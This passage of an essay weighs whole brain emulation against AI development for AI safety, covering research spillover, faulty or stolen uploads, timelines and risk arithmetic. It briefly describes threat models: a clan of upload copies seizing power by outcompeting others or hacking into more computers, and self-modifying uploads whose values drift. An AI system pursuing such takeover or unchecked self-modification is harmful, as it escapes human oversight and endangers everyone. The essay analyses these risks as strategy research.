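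A project could try to keep its results secret, but it would need thousands of instruments and workers for years, and some of the workers would take what they knew to other jobs. It could avoid studying how neurons learn, but then its uploads would stay coherent for perhaps a minute and couldn't do research. Or it could train a neural network to fill the gaps in its knowledge of the brain. That might produce something that works, but each gap filled this way makes the result less like the person and weakens the reason for trusting it.

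The percentages are rhetorical, since nobody can measure how much of the problem is solved. Some parts of the work are also much more useful to AI developers than others. A general learning rule would interest every AI company, while a map of one woman's synapses is largely a record of her life. This suggests funding scanners before models of neurons. A commenter on *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, who said they knew little about the field, expected the field to offer plenty of work that contributes little to neuromorphic AI. But developers might train networks to imitate recordings from many brains, much as language models imitate text, and scanning projects would produce such data for decades before anyone scanned a whole human brain.

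Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research may not help AI much, because a team can copy a brain without learning how its algorithms work. But Byrnes argues that nobody can tell whether a copy is complete without understanding those algorithms. If Byrnes is right, the teams most likely to succeed are also the ones most likely to discover something useful to AI developers.

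The history of AI is a better reason to expect neuroscience to have only a small effect on it. The idea of an artificial neural network came from biology, and the first networks that recognised images well owe something to studies of vision. But engineers and mathematicians, with little or no help from neuroscience, developed most of what current AI depends on, including backpropagation (the standard way of training a network), the transformer design behind language models, and training on human preferences.

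A rough calculation shows how small the average push might be. Suppose neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, and the world spends $1.5 billion a year on the relevant kind. Then an extra $100 million for emulation brings AI forward by

0.03 × (100 million / 1.5 billion) = 0.002 years,

or less than a day. However, averages are a poor guide to discoveries. If the same money has a 1% chance of revealing a mechanism that brings AI forward by a year, that adds 0.01 years, or five times as much. The size of the danger therefore depends on whether AI still lacks something that brains have and that engineers won't find by themselves. Rapid progress without neuroscience makes this less likely, but can't rule it out.

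### Slightly wrong and very powerful

An upload could be sane and still dangerous. The processes that change synapses are sensitive to chemistry. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines and lost sleep impair new memories. An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person after months on an untested drug, still coherent and recognisable but perhaps a little less careful or less troubled by hurting people.

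In one upload running at normal speed, such a fault might not matter much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person makes one disastrous decision in 50 years of work, and that the fault doubles this rate. A thousand copies running at ten times normal speed do 10,000 years of work in a year. In that year, perfect copies of the person would make 200 disastrous decisions, and copies with the fault would make 400. Because the copies share their faults, they may also make the same bad decision at the same time.

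Copies of one upload could also act together more easily than a thousand different people could. Salamon considered the possibility that a clan of such copies might take over, either by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking into more computers.

A fast upload might experience a century of work while mostly cut off from slower people, and nobody knows how that would affect her values. Running a few uploads together might prevent loneliness, since people lived in small bands for most of their history, but a small group with no outsiders can also develop strange beliefs.

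Uploads could also change themselves. An upload that wanted to be more intelligent could make many copies, alter each one at random, keep those that did best on a test, and repeat. Intelligence is much easier to test for than kindness, so the winners' values might drift as their scores rose. Hanson has argued that random changes would mostly damage a brain. Others reply that people can function with half a brain missing, but this is evidence only that brains tolerate damage and doesn't show that random changes can improve them.

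The first volunteers may make all this worse. If scanning is destructive and might fail, it will appeal more to people who like taking risks. For example, if 5% of people are reckless, and 10% of them volunteer compared with 1% of everyone else, reckless people would make up about a third of the volunteers. Experiments in self-improvement would select for recklessness again, because an upload running them has to be willing to create and delete many broken versions of itself.

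Supporters of uploads-first have proposed several precautions. In her 2011 abstract, Salamon suggested using what psychologists know about people to choose candidates, and designing institutions in which uploads would benefit from behaving well. But choosing well requires many applicants, and destructive scanning discourages cautious people from applying.

Another proposal is to start with people whose brains are already in storage. They have nothing left to lose by being scanned, so the first uploads could include people who were too cautious to be scanned while alive. But unless they took a full set of tests before they died, nobody could compare the uploads with the originals. The safest donor might be a cautious person who arranged to be preserved, took the tests, and agreed to be uploaded after death.

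Operators could also run uploads of several different people, who can notice one another's faults. If an upload starts to change, operators could restore her to an earlier state, which would protect the public if her judgement had deteriorated. But Salamon pointed out that "Big Brother" could use the same method to keep a person's goals fixed. A dictator, for example, could restore an upload who changed her mind about serving him.

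Keeping speeds low would give people time to react, but it would also remove much of the reason for wanting uploads. Salamon imagined a project with a four-year lead over its rivals, like the American lead on the atomic bomb. Its uploads would have 4,000 years to work on safety if they ran a thousand times faster than people, but only 20 years at five times normal speed. Present hardware probably couldn't run them much faster than that. If the model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a thousandfold speed-up leaves 0.1 microseconds for each step, but one exchange of messages across the network takes about one microsecond.

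Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also be safer, since more people would then be among the first uploads. Both points favour hurrying, but hurried uploads would have more faults. Slower computers would not correct those faults, though they would limit how much damage a faulty upload could do before someone stopped it.

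### Unequal, stolen and hurried uploads

A company can make an upload cheaper by lowering its quality. For example, it could use less computing power by running the simulation in time steps that are too long, and customers might have no way to tell. Linssen and Koene expect operators to sell uploads in tiers, priced by level of detail, speed and backup. They warn that the cheaper tiers could make uploaded people prone to mental illness, including disorders that no living brain can have.

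Richer people could pay to run their uploads faster. A faster upload would have an advantage in trading and other business and could spend the profits on more speed, so its lead could keep growing. People already buy advantages such as education, but extra speed would also give an upload more time to think and work each day.

Linssen and Koene think competition between operators could lower prices. That will happen only if customers can leave, which is difficult if each company's model runs only on its own hardware. They propose legal minimum standards of fidelity, and suggest that uploads might own the hardware they run on, as people own their bodies. A minimum standard would protect people from the worst products but also raise the price of the cheapest upload. A dying man who can afford only a substandard upload might object to a law that leaves him with none. But if the upload's judgement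 were impaired, his family and creditors would have to deal with the result.

Stealing an upload would affect more people than the one who was uploaded. Someone who copied the upload of a weapons designer would have her knowledge and a worker who could use it. Even without running the copy, a thief with good enough decoding methods might read her memories, so officials and executives who uploaded themselves would put other people's secrets at risk. Linssen and Koene also describe a virus that tortures an upload until somebody pays a ransom, which could give criminals power over anyone who loved the uploaded person or depended on their work.

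Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can keep control of their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe, and publishing the methods makes it safer still. If computing power is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and publishing the methods may increase the danger. They tentatively favour open research because they think defenders may be able to win.

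The amount of hardware needed to run an early upload would give it some protection against thieves. Storing 1,600 terabytes, within the range estimated earlier for a simple model of a human brain, takes 20,000 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Using that many stolen chips without anyone noticing would be difficult. But this protection disappears as computers improve, and a thief can keep a stolen file indefinitely until hardware is cheaper.

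The same cost limits the pressure to upload. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, one upload costs $40,000 an hour. Even at five times normal speed, the equivalent of one hour of human work costs $8,000, or 40 times as much as an expert who charges $200. At that price, uploads would not replace accountants. The early pressure would fall on people whose decisions are worth millions and on governments that fear a rival will upload its scientists first. Salamon noted that an arms race can make developers sacrifice safety for speed. She hoped emulation would reduce this problem, because people could prepare safeguards for human-like minds in advance, but rivals in a race might skip those safeguards too.

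If the price of an upload's work fell a thousandfold, an hour would cost $8. Ordinary workers might then have to choose between uploading and competing with people who had uploaded, even though no one had yet shown that uploads stay healthy for a whole career.

### When uploads could arrive

The most explicit forecast is an old one, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which simulated 100,000 futures with different assumptions about computers, scanners and neuroscience. In each, the first human emulation arrives once all three are good enough. The model assumes that the computing budget is between $1 million and $1 billion, that serious work on scanning begins within 30 years, and that scanning then takes about a decade to develop. Its assumptions about the required level of detail centre on electrophysiology (level 5 in the earlier table).

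In Sandberg's model, half of the futures in which emulation arrived had it by 2064, and the middle half of arrival dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. In about a fifth of all the futures, computers never became good enough. Using different historical computing data raised the chance of arrival before 2040 to 10%, so the early dates are especially uncertain. Sandberg said the model largely combined his own guesses.

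It also matters which technology arrives last. Computers were last in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If computers come last, people will have plenty of warning, because emulated animals will already be running. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of seemingly no progress. By then, computers might be so powerful that a million dollars would pay for thousands of emulations, or in extreme cases billions. That would be the abrupt change Eckersley and Sandberg hoped to avoid, although Sandberg didn't know how seriously to take the extreme cases.

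Newer estimates do not put human uploads much earlier. The Allen Institute's 2026 estimate of a few decades for a human roughly agrees with Sandberg's, even though tracing neurons has become much cheaper. Saad (2025) describes progress towards detailed human emulations as modest compared with progress in AI, and says they may not be feasible for decades. Davidad hoped for human uploads before 2040, but he was assuming unlimited money.

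AI is advancing much faster than uploading. Forecasts made in 2026 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, range from a few years away to around the middle of the century. If the early forecasts are right, AGI will almost certainly arrive before human uploads. Even if the late forecasts are right, uploads will arrive first only with some luck.

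None of these estimates for uploads fully accounts for research done by advanced AI. Such AI might trace neurons at almost no cost and design better experiments, but it would still have to wait one to three months for neurons grown in a dish to mature, and weeks for brain tissue to be prepared. Imaging a human brain with LICONN would take about 900,000 years on a single microscope. If engineers made each microscope 56 times faster, matching existing ones with coarser resolution, 16,000 of them could finish in a year. The AI would also have to show that its method works in mice before anyone tried it on a person. Six months from AGI to the first human upload would be extremely optimistic, and more than a year seems more likely. By then, people would already have made many of the decisions that uploads were supposed to help with.

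### What follows for each side

People who favour developing uploads before advanced AI have to account for two dangerous transitions instead of one. Salamon and Bostrom both expected uploads to lead to more powerful AI, since uploaded researchers could design it faster than living ones. Developing uploads first would therefore be safer only if it reduced the danger from the later AI by more than the danger it added.

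Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes first, and that uploads would halve this to 10%. If the arrival of uploads has its own chance *u* of causing a catastrophe, the total risk with uploads first is

u + (1 − u) × 0.10,

which is below 20% only if *u* is below about 11%. If *u* is 5%, the total is 14.5%, an improvement of 5.5 percentage points.

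But funding emulation only raises the chance that uploads come first. If a large programme has a 5% chance of making that happen, it reduces the risk by 0.05 × 5.5 ≈ 0.28 points on average. If in the other 95% of cases its discoveries speed up AI and add half a point to the risk, they increase it by 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48 points on average, and the programme does more harm than good. Salamon said the part of the plan she was most uncertain about was whether anyone could make emulation come first. AI's lead has made this harder since her talk.

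A pause in AI development could allow time to develop uploads, but only if it lasted long enough. If governments paused AI before it could do much of the research, uploads might still take 30 years, and a pause with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has only a 21% chance of lasting that long. If they waited until AI could finish developing uploads within a year, the pause could be much shorter, but the dangerous AI would already exist, and the emulation project would probably need to use it.

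Spending more on emulation now would help little in the second case. Suppose the work takes 12 months and the pause has a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month. The pause then has a 35% chance of lasting long enough. If earlier spending shortens the work by ten days, that chance rises to 36%. People who want a pause therefore have better reason to work on making it last than on speeding up uploads, and they need other arguments for the pause in case uploads never come.

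Opponents of the research can point out that uploads will probably arrive too late to make AGI safer. But rapid progress in AI also weakens their main objection, that the research could speed up AI, because companies advancing quickly without neuroscience may gain little from it. Whether the research is worthwhile then depends on its value to medicine and to people who want to be uploaded, and on the harm that faulty or stolen uploads could do.

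Their objection would become strong again if current AI methods stalled. Uploads would then have more time to arrive first, but a mechanism found in the brain might also let AI developers make progress again. A pause that restricted the training of large models but not neuroscience would create a similar problem. Emulation researchers could publish what they learned about the brain during the pause, and AI companies could use those findings as soon as it ended.
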